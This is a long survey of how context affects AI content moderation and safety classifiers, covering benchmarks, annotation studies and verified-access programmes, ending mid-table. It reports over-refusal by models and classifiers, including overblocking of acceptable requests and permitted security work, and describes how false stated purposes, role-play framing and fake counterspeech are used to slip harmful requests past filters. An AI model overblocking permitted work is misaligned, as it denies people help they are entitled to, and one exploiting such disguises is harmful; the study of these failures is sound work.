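Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page reports how often seven models from 2024 or earlier matched the human majority. The models' judgments came from a direct yes or no, a rating from 1 to 10, or the probability the model assigned to each answer.

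| Model | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 70B) | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between models and people, particularly among commercial models in safe contexts, where people accepted an answer and the model did not. These models overblocked even though they had the fact that made the request acceptable. Commercial models ranked both first and last in the table, so they were not uniformly worse.

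Scores of 78% to 89% are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that ignored the context would give the same answer to both versions of a query, so it would get exactly one of them right whenever the human majority changed its answer between the two. If the majority changed its answer in a share f of the pairs, the model could score as high as 1 − f/2. That limit is 50% if the majority changed its answer every time, but 80% if it did so for only 40% of the queries. It would be fairer to take only the pairs in which the majority changed its answer and measure how often the model made the same change.

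### When models turn to context

Sun and colleagues state the context explicitly, but on a social network a moderator has to weigh a mixture of clues, such as the author's profile and other people's replies. The sociologist Thomas Davidson has studied how people and models weigh such clues. His first audit found that people and vision-language models, which take images and text together, used the features of a post in similar ways. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson 2025, revised November 2026) repeats the task with six models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

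The experiment uses 210,000 synthetic posts that vary in topic, swearing, the slur they contain, if any, the author's race and gender, whether replies are positive or negative, and the number of likes. Each of 1,854 people saw fifteen random pairs and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy based on X's. The models received the same pairs. Davidson timed the people and counted the tokens, or pieces of text, in the models' reasoning.

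When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer, and the models' reasoning grew by between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B). For individual decisions, human time and model effort were weakly correlated, at 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over each combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were identical.

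Davidson's explanation is that both people and models compare the most offensive words first and consider the rest only if those words don't settle the matter. This is an efficient way to rank two posts but a poor way to apply an exception. A judge who used it in *Jersild* would have convicted the journalist, because the racist remarks would have settled the matter before the judge considered their context. Davidson's participants had to pick one post from each pair, though, so his results don't show whether context could have cleared a post altogether.

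Davidson suggests that platforms could use the length of a model's reasoning to decide which cases to send to human reviewers. That might work well for close comparisons. It is less promising for the bare clip of the bombed street, because a model may conclude quickly that the clip shows dead bodies, and the missing fact would not make its reasoning any longer. A written chain of reasoning also may not record what produced the answer, and Davidson acknowledges that he could not test whether it does.

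### Definitions are not facts

"Context" can mean a fact that changes the right answer, or an explanation that helps the reader understand the content. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests the second kind. Its researchers gave models that judge safety a short note explaining a regional term, or one that had come into use after the model's training, while keeping the policy and the correct label the same. They then measured how often the verdict flipped:

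sensitivity = (number of verdicts that change when the note is added) / (number of items)

They tracked accuracy as well as the flip rate, because a model that changed its answers too easily, or even at random, could have a high flip rate and look very sensitive to context.

Reclaimed slurs show why an explanation may not be enough. The same word can express solidarity when a member of the group uses it and contempt when an outsider does. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post. One prompt gave only the task, and another added definitions and explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use.

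No system reliably agreed with the community, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The added definitions could influence only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and they changed those systems' justifications more than their decisions. Platform staff who read only the justifications might think the definitions had worked.

Part of the difficulty is that the annotators' question began "Suppose the author is in-group", which told them something a moderator usually doesn't know. A definition of reclamation explains why the author's identity matters, but it doesn't give the model that identity. The comparison has other limits. Three of the moderation systems do not label slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted any flag as "derogatory", even though a system might have flagged a post for another reason. The general-purpose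 models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### More context can make judgements worse

Telling a model who is speaking can make its judgments more biased. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, attributed the same utterances to speakers of different races and genders, sometimes in words and sometimes with a picture. They then asked four open-source models that accept images and text how polite or offensive each utterance was. Stating the speaker's race in words sharply increased bias. The models were far more likely to call an utterance "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person.

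Knowing that the author is Black should make a model less likely to read a reclaimed slur as hostile, but a model with this bias might become more likely to do so. An operator therefore can't assume that giving the model a legally relevant fact will improve its decisions. The operator would have to test whether it does, and for which users.

Stated intent also has problems. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of requests to AI assistants. Each set keeps the task the same but varies the purpose, which is benign, malicious or ambiguous ("dual-use"). Four paraphrases of each ambiguous request bring the total to 805 prompts. An assistant should help fully with the benign request, answer the ambiguous one without dangerous detail, and refuse or redirect the malicious one.

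Across 20 models, the answers to an ambiguous request and its paraphrases were all safe in only 53% of sets and all unsafe in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the model gave both safe and unsafe answers when only the wording changed. The researchers also gave each model a usefulness score from 0 to 1, counting unsafe answers as zero. The average was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. These scores include the malicious requests, which leave little room for useful help.

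The researchers then tested why the models had answered unsafely. They showed each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked whether the right response was full help, limited help or refusal. Some models often chose full help, so they had not identified the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose limited help or refusal, although it had not followed that judgement when it answered. Better context would do little for a model that can already identify the right response but doesn't give it.

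Uppaal and colleagues used one AI model to write the prompts and another to grade the answers, though people checked samples of both. Small differences between models mean little when AI does the writing and grading, but a quarter of the sets changed with the wording, which is not small. The test also concerns assistants, which can respond to doubt with a partial answer, while a classifier that must allow or block has fewer options.

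Sometimes the missing context concerns the person who receives the content. *Safe for Whom?* examines advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators who knew nothing about a highly vulnerable user rated the answers 5 out of 7, or "safe", while evaluators who knew the user's circumstances rated the same answers 3 out of 7, or "somewhat unsafe". A follow-up experiment, using details that people said they would disclose, cast doubt on whether the gap would close if users included relevant facts in their questions. The users who most need a cautious answer may not know which facts would prompt one.

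### Can anyone trust a stated purpose?

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the context, so it was true by definition. In CASE-Bench, the human judges and the models can both rely on what they are told about who is making a query and why. A deployed system gets the same kind of statement from someone who may be lying. False claims of purpose are a common way to get past filters, and *Context Misleads LLMs* notes that malicious users surround harmful requests with deceptive context.

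Courts also hear false claims, but they can test them. In *Katigbak*, a judge could look for plans, drafts or correspondence about the supposed exhibition. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. An honest artist can usually produce some evidence easily, while a dishonest one has to fabricate it and may be caught. This difference makes the artist's claim informative, whereas a false caption is as easy to write as a true one.

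A classifier usually receives only the assertion. The gap is especially clear under British law, because a platform must judge a repost by the reposter's likely state of mind, and the reposter writes the caption. If the model accepts captions as true, anyone can benefit by copying the archive's wording. If it ignores all captions, it goes back to scoring every clip 0.10.

A platform can give some weight to facts that are harder to fake, such as how long an account has existed or what it posted before the attack. But a witness with a new account has no such history, and using account histories raises the privacy objections that Ofcom accepted when it refused to add users' connections to its list. Cryptographically signed metadata can record where a file came from and who edited it, but Guan and colleagues point out that users can remove it and platforms may lose it when they re-encode the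 file. Even when the metadata survives, it shows where the footage came from, which would be the same for the newsroom, the archive and the supporter of the attack.

### Checking people before they ask

Some AI companies now relax their safeguards for users whose identity they have checked in advance. They have done this most visibly in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may need the same information about a flaw. In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its programme from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on some security tasks.

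Approval is not automatic, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* page lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely among the factors the company weighs. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, an organisation's answers and attestations become part of its contract with the company, so a false statement of purpose in an application has legal weight that one in an ordinary prompt does not.

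Anthropic publishes more detailed terms. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, replaced a single level of access with three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
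| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

An individual applicant needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Every applicant describes their intended work. For Red Team Access, which covers attacks on systems with the owners' consent, Anthropic also wants evidence it can check independently. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information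 about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government.

Verification establishes who somebody is and what their organisation does, but not why they are making a particular request. Anthropic therefore keeps some limits in every tier, including bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent". It also requires participants, except some organisations with an existing exemption, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Unlike a classifier reading a single prompt, the company is dealing with a known person who could lose access.

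The main objection to such programmes is that they shut out legitimate people who lack the right papers, and Anthropic's own terms support this objection. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, however skilled she is, and a competent testing firm that opened six months ago may have to wait for the higher tier. The criteria favour people with an employer, a certificate or a published record, and leave out some of the best evidence about a newcomer, such as the quality of her questions.

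A writer for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports asking Claude, under the earlier version of the programme, about a worm that was targeting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The safeguards blocked the question and directed the writer to the verification form. This is a single anecdote, and the same writer might now qualify, because the current Defense Access tier covers malware analysis and accepts individuals. Anthropic also says that people don't need verification to review code or patch known flaws, and it lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. However, it warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work by approved users.

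Verification also does little to help people without credentials. Suppose a platform ran a similar scheme for war footage, and 90 of the 900 documentary posters obtained a credential while none of the 100 glorifying posters did. The platform could safely leave those 90 clips up. Among the other 910, the share that glorify the attack would rise from 10% to 11%, so a content-only classifier would treat them a little more harshly. An established archive could apply for a credential before the next attack, but a resident who filmed the bombing from his window would be among the 910 without one.

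## Do classifiers confuse discussing harm with doing it?

A user replies to a stranger, "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." A moderator can tell from the sentence alone, without credentials or account history, that the user is objecting to hatred. Researchers call such replies counterspeech. Philosophers distinguish between using hateful words, which means asserting them, and mentioning them, which means quoting or discussing them, often to object. A classifier that flags this reply makes a mistake even though its input contained the information it needed.

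### HateCheck's paired sentences

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested which distinctions hate speech classifiers miss, since a good average score can hide a consistent failure. They first interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. One said that people quote someone to call them out, "but that will get picked up by the system".

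Their test has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 groups. Eighteen groups express hatred in different ways, such as threats, slurs or misspelled insults. The other eleven contain harmless sentences, which the researchers wrote by changing hateful ones as little as possible, so that "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Each group tests one distinction, so repeated errors in a group suggest a particular confusion. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers kept only those that at least four labelled as intended.

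The researchers ran the test on four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were copies of BERT, a small language model, which they had each trained on a different collection of tweets. The other two were commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of harmless sentences each system flagged as hateful.

| Harmless sentences | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
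|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections that quote hate | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Objections that refer to hate directly | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| Denials, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 61% | 67% | 72% | 82% |
| Harmless swearing | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Perspective flagged about 90% of the hateful sentences, more than any other system, but it was also the most likely to flag counterspeech that objected to them. SiftNinja flagged far less counterspeech, but it also flagged only 9% of the hateful sentences.

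### Teaching a model about use and mention

HateCheck's sentences come mostly from templates. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, used fuller replies that people had written to oppose particular statements. The replies to hate came from two existing collections written by human experts. The replies to misinformation, many of them about COVID vaccines, came from social media users and recruited writers. Across 1,826 pairs of statement and reply, the longest shared phrase averaged 3.4 words. For example, one reply repeats the claim that Jews are born greedy in order to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

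The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked the simpler question of whether the text was hateful or was misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 9% of the replies to hate and 10% of the replies to misinformation, so it often judged a reply correctly even when it had mistaken mention for use. Older classifiers did worse. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate, and a fake-news detector flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation.

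Next, the researchers changed GPT-4's prompt. One version added an instruction that mentioning hateful or false language to rebut it is not hateful or false. Another added examples of use and mention with the correct answers. The fullest version had both, and its examples showed the model how to decide step by step whether a text used or mentioned the language before classifying it.

| GPT-4's prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hate missed | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | Misinformation missed |
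|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 8.9% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Instruction | 5.4% | 20.2% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 20.2% | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 22.4% | 4.2% | 10.4% |

The fullest prompt removed more than four-fifths of the errors on replies to hate and almost three-fifths of those on replies to misinformation. GPT-4 still flagged about one in 24 people who were correcting a false claim, and it missed slightly more real hate and misinformation than before. The older GPT-3.5's false alarms on misinformation fell by 73%, but it also caught 27% less real misinformation, which suggests that the prompt had partly just made it more lenient. Gligorić and colleagues did not measure how often people would make the same mistakes.

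### Why an objection looks like an attack

Classifiers most likely make this mistake because the words that predict a harmful label also appear in objections to harm. If 95% of the training posts that contain a certain slur are attacks, a model can label 95% of them correctly by flagging every post with the slur. Learning the phrases that mark an objection could improve its results on only the other 5%, so training does little to teach the model those phrases.

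Real training data can be nearly this lopsided. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, examined HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts, and found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups had a hate label.

If this explanation is right, the same model should fail on different words after training on different data. HateCheck found this in two copies of BERT trained on different datasets. One correctly passed 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word but flagged every reclaimed use of "queer". The other flagged every reclaimed use of the n-word but correctly passed 11 of 15 reclaimed uses of "queer". Both handled swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data included plenty of harmless swearing.

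The *Lost in Moderation* audit tested whether changing only a group's name changes the score, by swapping words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores at all five services. The effect was small for some other groups, and words for Latino people often scored lower than the corresponding majority words, so naming a minority group does not always raise a post's score. Among the 928 false positives the auditors read, counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's errors, while neutral sentences that named a group accounted for up to 27%.

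A classifier's sensitivity to a group's name can affect both how much hate it misses and how often it wrongly flags replies that oppose hate. In the study by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-3.5 caught 98% of the hate against Jews and wrongly flagged 14% of the replies that opposed it. For migrants, it caught only 54% of the hate but wrongly flagged under 1% of the replies.

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, removed the shortcut altogether. They wrote 416 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin script, in which each slur appears as often in harmless sentences as in misogynistic ones. They gave a model credit for a pair only if it labelled both halves correctly:

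pair consistency = (pairs with both labels correct) / (all pairs)

Consistency, the share of pairs in which a model classifies both sentences correctly, is harder to achieve than accuracy, because a model that flags every slur gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. On the slur pairs, the best of several simple models, which only counted words and strings of letters, reached 93% accuracy and 82% consistency. Even a basic model can therefore learn much of the distinction when the slur does not help predict the label.

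However, the models may have learned a narrower distinction than the one between use and mention. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's main example, a sentence reporting that someone called a woman a slur counts as misogynistic, and a sentence saying that it is wrong to call her that counts as harmless. A journalist or the woman's friend could have written the first sentence. A model could label both sentences correctly by detecting condemnation, but it would then flag neutral reporting of the kind the Strasbourg court protected in *Jersild*.

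### Dialect and reclaimed words

Classifiers can also flag people who are neither attacking anyone nor discussing an attack. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence on African American English. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Another 2019 study trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five.

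Part of the problem here was the labels. A model that agreed perfectly with the annotators would have reproduced their bias, and more examples labelled the same way would not have helped. When Sap's team told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Later work by Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the dialect as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A classifier that learned from those annotators would block too many posts by Black users and also protect them less from abuse.

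More recent studies have found the same pattern. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English. Some of that gap could come from differences in topic between the two sets of texts. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same texts in both dialects. It tested reward models, which learn from human preferences and score an assistant's answers during training. These models were 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often scored the mainstream version higher.

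Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for language models too. Chance and Chang measured how well eight systems agreed with community members' judgements, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, and almost every score for the n-word was below zero. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both after the researchers had added definitions to their prompts. WildGuard, a guard model built to judge requests to AI assistants, flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request. The posts were not requests to an assistant, but a platform that removed everything WildGuard flagged would have removed all of them.

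### Where newer models have caught up

Using a language model did not solve the problem by itself. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck, with various definitions of hate speech in the prompt. On posts that quote hate speech to object to it, the average error rate was 94% for Llama 3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral, so Llama 3 did worse than Perspective had in 2020. Llama 3 did much better than Perspective on denials of hateful statements, with an error rate of 37% compared with 96%.

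Sabadin and colleagues ran a newer comparison, on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They tested a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models from 2025. They compared harmless look-alikes, including counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, with hateful statements that contain no slur, swearing or open insult. The results for English were:

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking score |
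|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. It does not depend on the threshold. PolyGuard flags most of the harmless sentences at its usual threshold, but it ranks the two groups better than the other classifiers do, so it might work well with a higher threshold. Individual native speakers reached 0.99 on a comparable measure.

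The gains did not extend to every language. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, all three guard models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, while native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi.

These guard models were tested outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to an assistant. But HateCheck has been public for years, so it may have been in their training data. Sabadin and colleagues also run or advise a company that sells behaviour-based harm detection, the approach their paper recommends, though they did not test its products.

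Large models now rarely mistake plainly worded English objections to hate for hate itself. In 2024, GPT-4 with a good prompt wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of replies to hate, and much stronger models have been released since. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's test, a frontier language model labelled all 416 Hinglish sentences correctly, although it had helped to write them. The confusion is still common in smaller guard models, in some languages, and with reclaimed slurs, where the correct label often depends on who is speaking.

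### Questions that sound dangerous

AI assistants make a similar mistake when they refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words. Boicel's *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (2024) describes informal trials of GPT-4 that began in September 2023. When she typed a quotation from a Malcolm X speech that contained the n-word, she got a content warning that didn't mention the speaker or the history. When she uploaded a screenshot of the same quotation, the system explained it. The trials show how a filter on typed words can block an explanation that the model can give, though Boicel calls them "not scientific" and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

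Researchers measure this problem, called over-refusal, with tests such as XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training assistants to refuse more selectively, uses WildGuard to measure the share of the 250 safe prompts that an assistant refuses. An assistant that answered everything would get a perfect score, so the paper's other test is also needed. That test has 1,539 prompts that deserve refusal and 1,539 counterparts that deserve an answer, and the paper reports the refusal rate for each group separately. If WildGuard's verdict is unreadable, the evaluation counts the answer as a non-refusal, so the over-refusal figures may be slightly too low.

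Prompts that involve fiction or role play are harder for guard models to classify, because people use both to disguise harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests its own guard model on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts in a similar style. The model flagged 96.7% of the harmful prompts and 9% of the harmless ones, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

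The 99% reflects a high base rate, since those figures imply between nine and ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, about a tenth of the guard's flags would be correct. The guard would probably do better than that in a real service, because most everyday prompts are easier to judge than these, although novelists and game players write many prompts in this style.

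### Harm in the form of an objection

Getting a classifier to flag less discussion of abuse can also make it miss more real abuse. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which increased the risk of missing real abuse. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's test, the best simple model let through all 72 objections that contained a slur, but also 14 of the 72 attacks.

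Reassuring words can mislead a classifier just as alarming ones do. *Lost in Moderation* found that words such as "lucky", "health" and "respect" made commercial services more likely to pass hateful statements. It also tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements in which the hate is mostly implicit. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones.

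The same weakness could help someone who presents harmful material as education. Uppaal and colleagues found that assistants often gave unsafe answers to requests whose purpose was merely ambiguous, so a writer may not need a convincing educational pretext. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might let harmful content spread as counterspeech. A propagandist could write that some people wrongly believe a certain group is dangerous, and then spend pages making the case for that belief.

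HateCheck, the pairs that Gligorić and colleagues used, and the Hinglish test would not detect this trick, because their objections are sincere and none of their attacks is disguised as one. A model that passed any text containing "it is wrong to say" could therefore do well on the counterspeech in all three. Testing for the trick would require sets of three texts: an attack, a sincere objection that quotes it, and a version of the attack that borrows the objection's opening words.

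## Can context be learned from labelled examples?

The labels in such a test could reflect only what the annotators saw. Annotators who see only the clip of the bombed street give it the same label whether the archive or the supporter of the attack posted it, even if the caption would have changed their minds.

Annotators often have to label an example without knowing the fact that would settle the label. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators labelling recorded speech at first agreed unanimously on only 66% of the samples. They could not tell whether one speaker was swearing in jest, or whether others were quoting or reading aloud. They were also told not to guess speakers' identities, so they could not settle whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed. After long discussion they reached a consensus on every sample but one. A model trained on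 labels like these would receive a definite answer for each sample, even though nobody had found out what the speaker meant.

Engineers cannot repair such labels by giving the model the missing context later. If annotators never saw the captions, the captions could not have influenced their labels. For any given clip, the share of "harmful" labels is therefore the same whatever the caption:

P(harmful label | clip, caption) = P(harmful label | clip)

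Training pushes the score towards that share, so a model that learned this dataset perfectly would ignore captions. A model can learn to use captions only if the people who label the examples have read them.

### Judging the same post twice

Several teams have measured how much context matters by collecting two sets of judgements on the same posts, one with the surrounding conversation and one without. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) used tweets. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used posts from the public Civil Comments dataset, and *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) used Reddit posts.

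| Study | Posts | Context shown | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 | Previous comment, discussion title | 9 posts became toxic and 4 stopped being toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 | Earlier tweets in the thread | The abusive share fell from 18% to 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 | Previous comment | The share of annotators calling a post toxic fell for 24% of posts and rose for 10% |
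| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 | Previous comment | 38% of posts got a different label |

The 38% is high partly because of how Yu and colleagues chose their posts and labels. They looked for threads containing hate words, and their annotators chose between hate, neutral and "counter-hate", meaning a reply that opposes hate. Such a reply is hard to recognise without seeing the comment it answers. In one exchange, a commenter described a disgusting thing he would put in a woman's mailbox, and someone replied that the poor mail carrier didn't deserve that. Annotators who saw only the reply called it neutral, while those who saw both comments called it counter-hate.

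Of the replies that annotators labelled counter-hate when they could see the previous comment, only 26% got the same label without it. Another 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hateful. (These figures follow the rows of the paper's table, which the paper's text interprets in the opposite direction.) A model trained on the context-free labels would overblock counterspeech even if it reproduced them perfectly, because it would classify nearly a fifth of these replies as hateful.

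In these studies, context mostly made Wikipedia comments look worse and tweets look better. "Great argument!" sounds friendly, but less so as a reply to a comment that calls someone inherently stupid. Tweets looked better because friends often swear at each other without meaning harm. Menini and colleagues measured how strongly profanity was associated with the label "abusive", where 1 is a perfect association. The association was 0.77 when annotators saw single tweets and 0.39 when they saw the thread.

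Annotators of the Civil Comments posts also became more lenient with context. Xenos and colleagues call this consistent with the Wikipedia study, although that study had reported an increase in toxicity. Part of the difference may be that only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments looked toxic on their own, so context could make many more comments look toxic than harmless. But most of the Civil Comments posts also looked harmless at first, so this can't be the whole explanation.

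Some of the changes would have happened without any context. The judgements with and without context usually came from different people, and people disagree even when they see the same thing. Xenos and colleagues compared ten original annotators per post with five new ones, so small shifts in a post's score could easily be due to chance. When they reduced each score to a yes or no, the answer changed for only about 5% of the posts, close to the proportion on Wikipedia.

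The amount of conversation annotators see may also matter. Menini and colleagues found that annotators called 12% of tweets abusive after seeing one earlier tweet, but only 6% after seeing more than five. When annotators saw the tweets on their own, they called 20% of those from the shorter threads abusive and 14% of those from the longer ones, so reading more of the thread explains only part of the gap.

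### Do models use the conversation?

Conversational context has changed people's judgements much more reliably than it has improved models. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on 20,000 further Wikipedia comments, half of which annotators had labelled with the previous comment in view. Adding the previous comment to the model's input did not consistently improve performance. The ranking scores of the two best systems rose from 78% and 79% to about 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which left about thirty for each test, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

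In the Twitter study, the best model's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.77 when Menini and colleagues switched to labels and inputs that included context. They tested each model against its own set of labels, so the drop shows that in-context labels are harder to predict, not that context confuses models. The labels are probably harder to predict because swearing no longer reliably predicts them. To learn whether the extra input helped, the researchers would have had to test a model without it on the same in-context labels.

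Yu and colleagues' best model scored 0.61 when it received only the reply and 0.64 when it also received the previous comment. In nearly half of the mistakes that the context corrected, the reply alone didn't contain enough information.

A newer comparison, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), found an even smaller benefit from context. It trained four language models on 7,388 pairs of comments and replies in English and Danish. The models judged whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the comment it answered. The best model's average F1 was 81.6% without the original comment and 82.0% with it. Another model scored two points lower with the comment.

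The result for agreement is the most surprising, because agreement is a relation between two texts. Yet the best model scored 0.71 when given only the reply and 0.72 when also given the comment it responded to. Replies evidently contain many clues to whether the writer agrees, and the model learned to rely on those clues instead of comparing the texts. Dencker and colleagues chose small models that can run on modest computers, so larger ones might make better use of the comment.

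Earlier results were just as mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists gains of two to six F1 points from adding headlines, usernames or previous comments, but notes that generic context often made no difference or lowered performance. In *Humans Need Context, What about Machines?* (2024), Bourgeade, Li and colleagues also found that people need the conversation to label posts accurately, while models have benefited from it inconsistently. They examined the limits of the usual method, which joins the post and its context into one input, and tried two alternative designs.

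One reason is probably that context changes few labels in these datasets, so a model gains little in training from using it. Xenos and colleagues found support for this when they ran Google's Perspective on their posts. Giving Perspective the previous comment clearly reduced its errors only on posts where context had changed the human score by at least 0.2. The benefit disappeared across the whole dataset because thousands of posts needed no context.

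They therefore trained a model to predict which posts are sensitive to context, using only the post itself. They used it to select 250 likely candidates from about two million comments, and new annotators found that more of these depended on context than did comments in a random sample of 250. A platform could use such a model to build better training sets, or to tell moderators when to open the thread. A similar model for video might flag footage of bombings as likely to depend on its caption, even without the caption as input.

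All these experiments used nearby messages as context, but courts often need to know about the speaker's purpose or the work as a whole. A previous comment may not reveal either.

### Artworks and nudity filters

A model can also make mistakes when its training examples differ from the material it will classify. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available filters: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (which Yahoo used) and Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble). The campaign group Don't Delete Art supplied images of 143 contemporary works that platforms, most often Instagram, had removed between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

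They also tried CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to match images with words. They gave CLIP up to five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and up to five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity". CLIP then classified each image by the phrases that matched it best.

| System | Censored art accepted | WikiArt nudes accepted | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|
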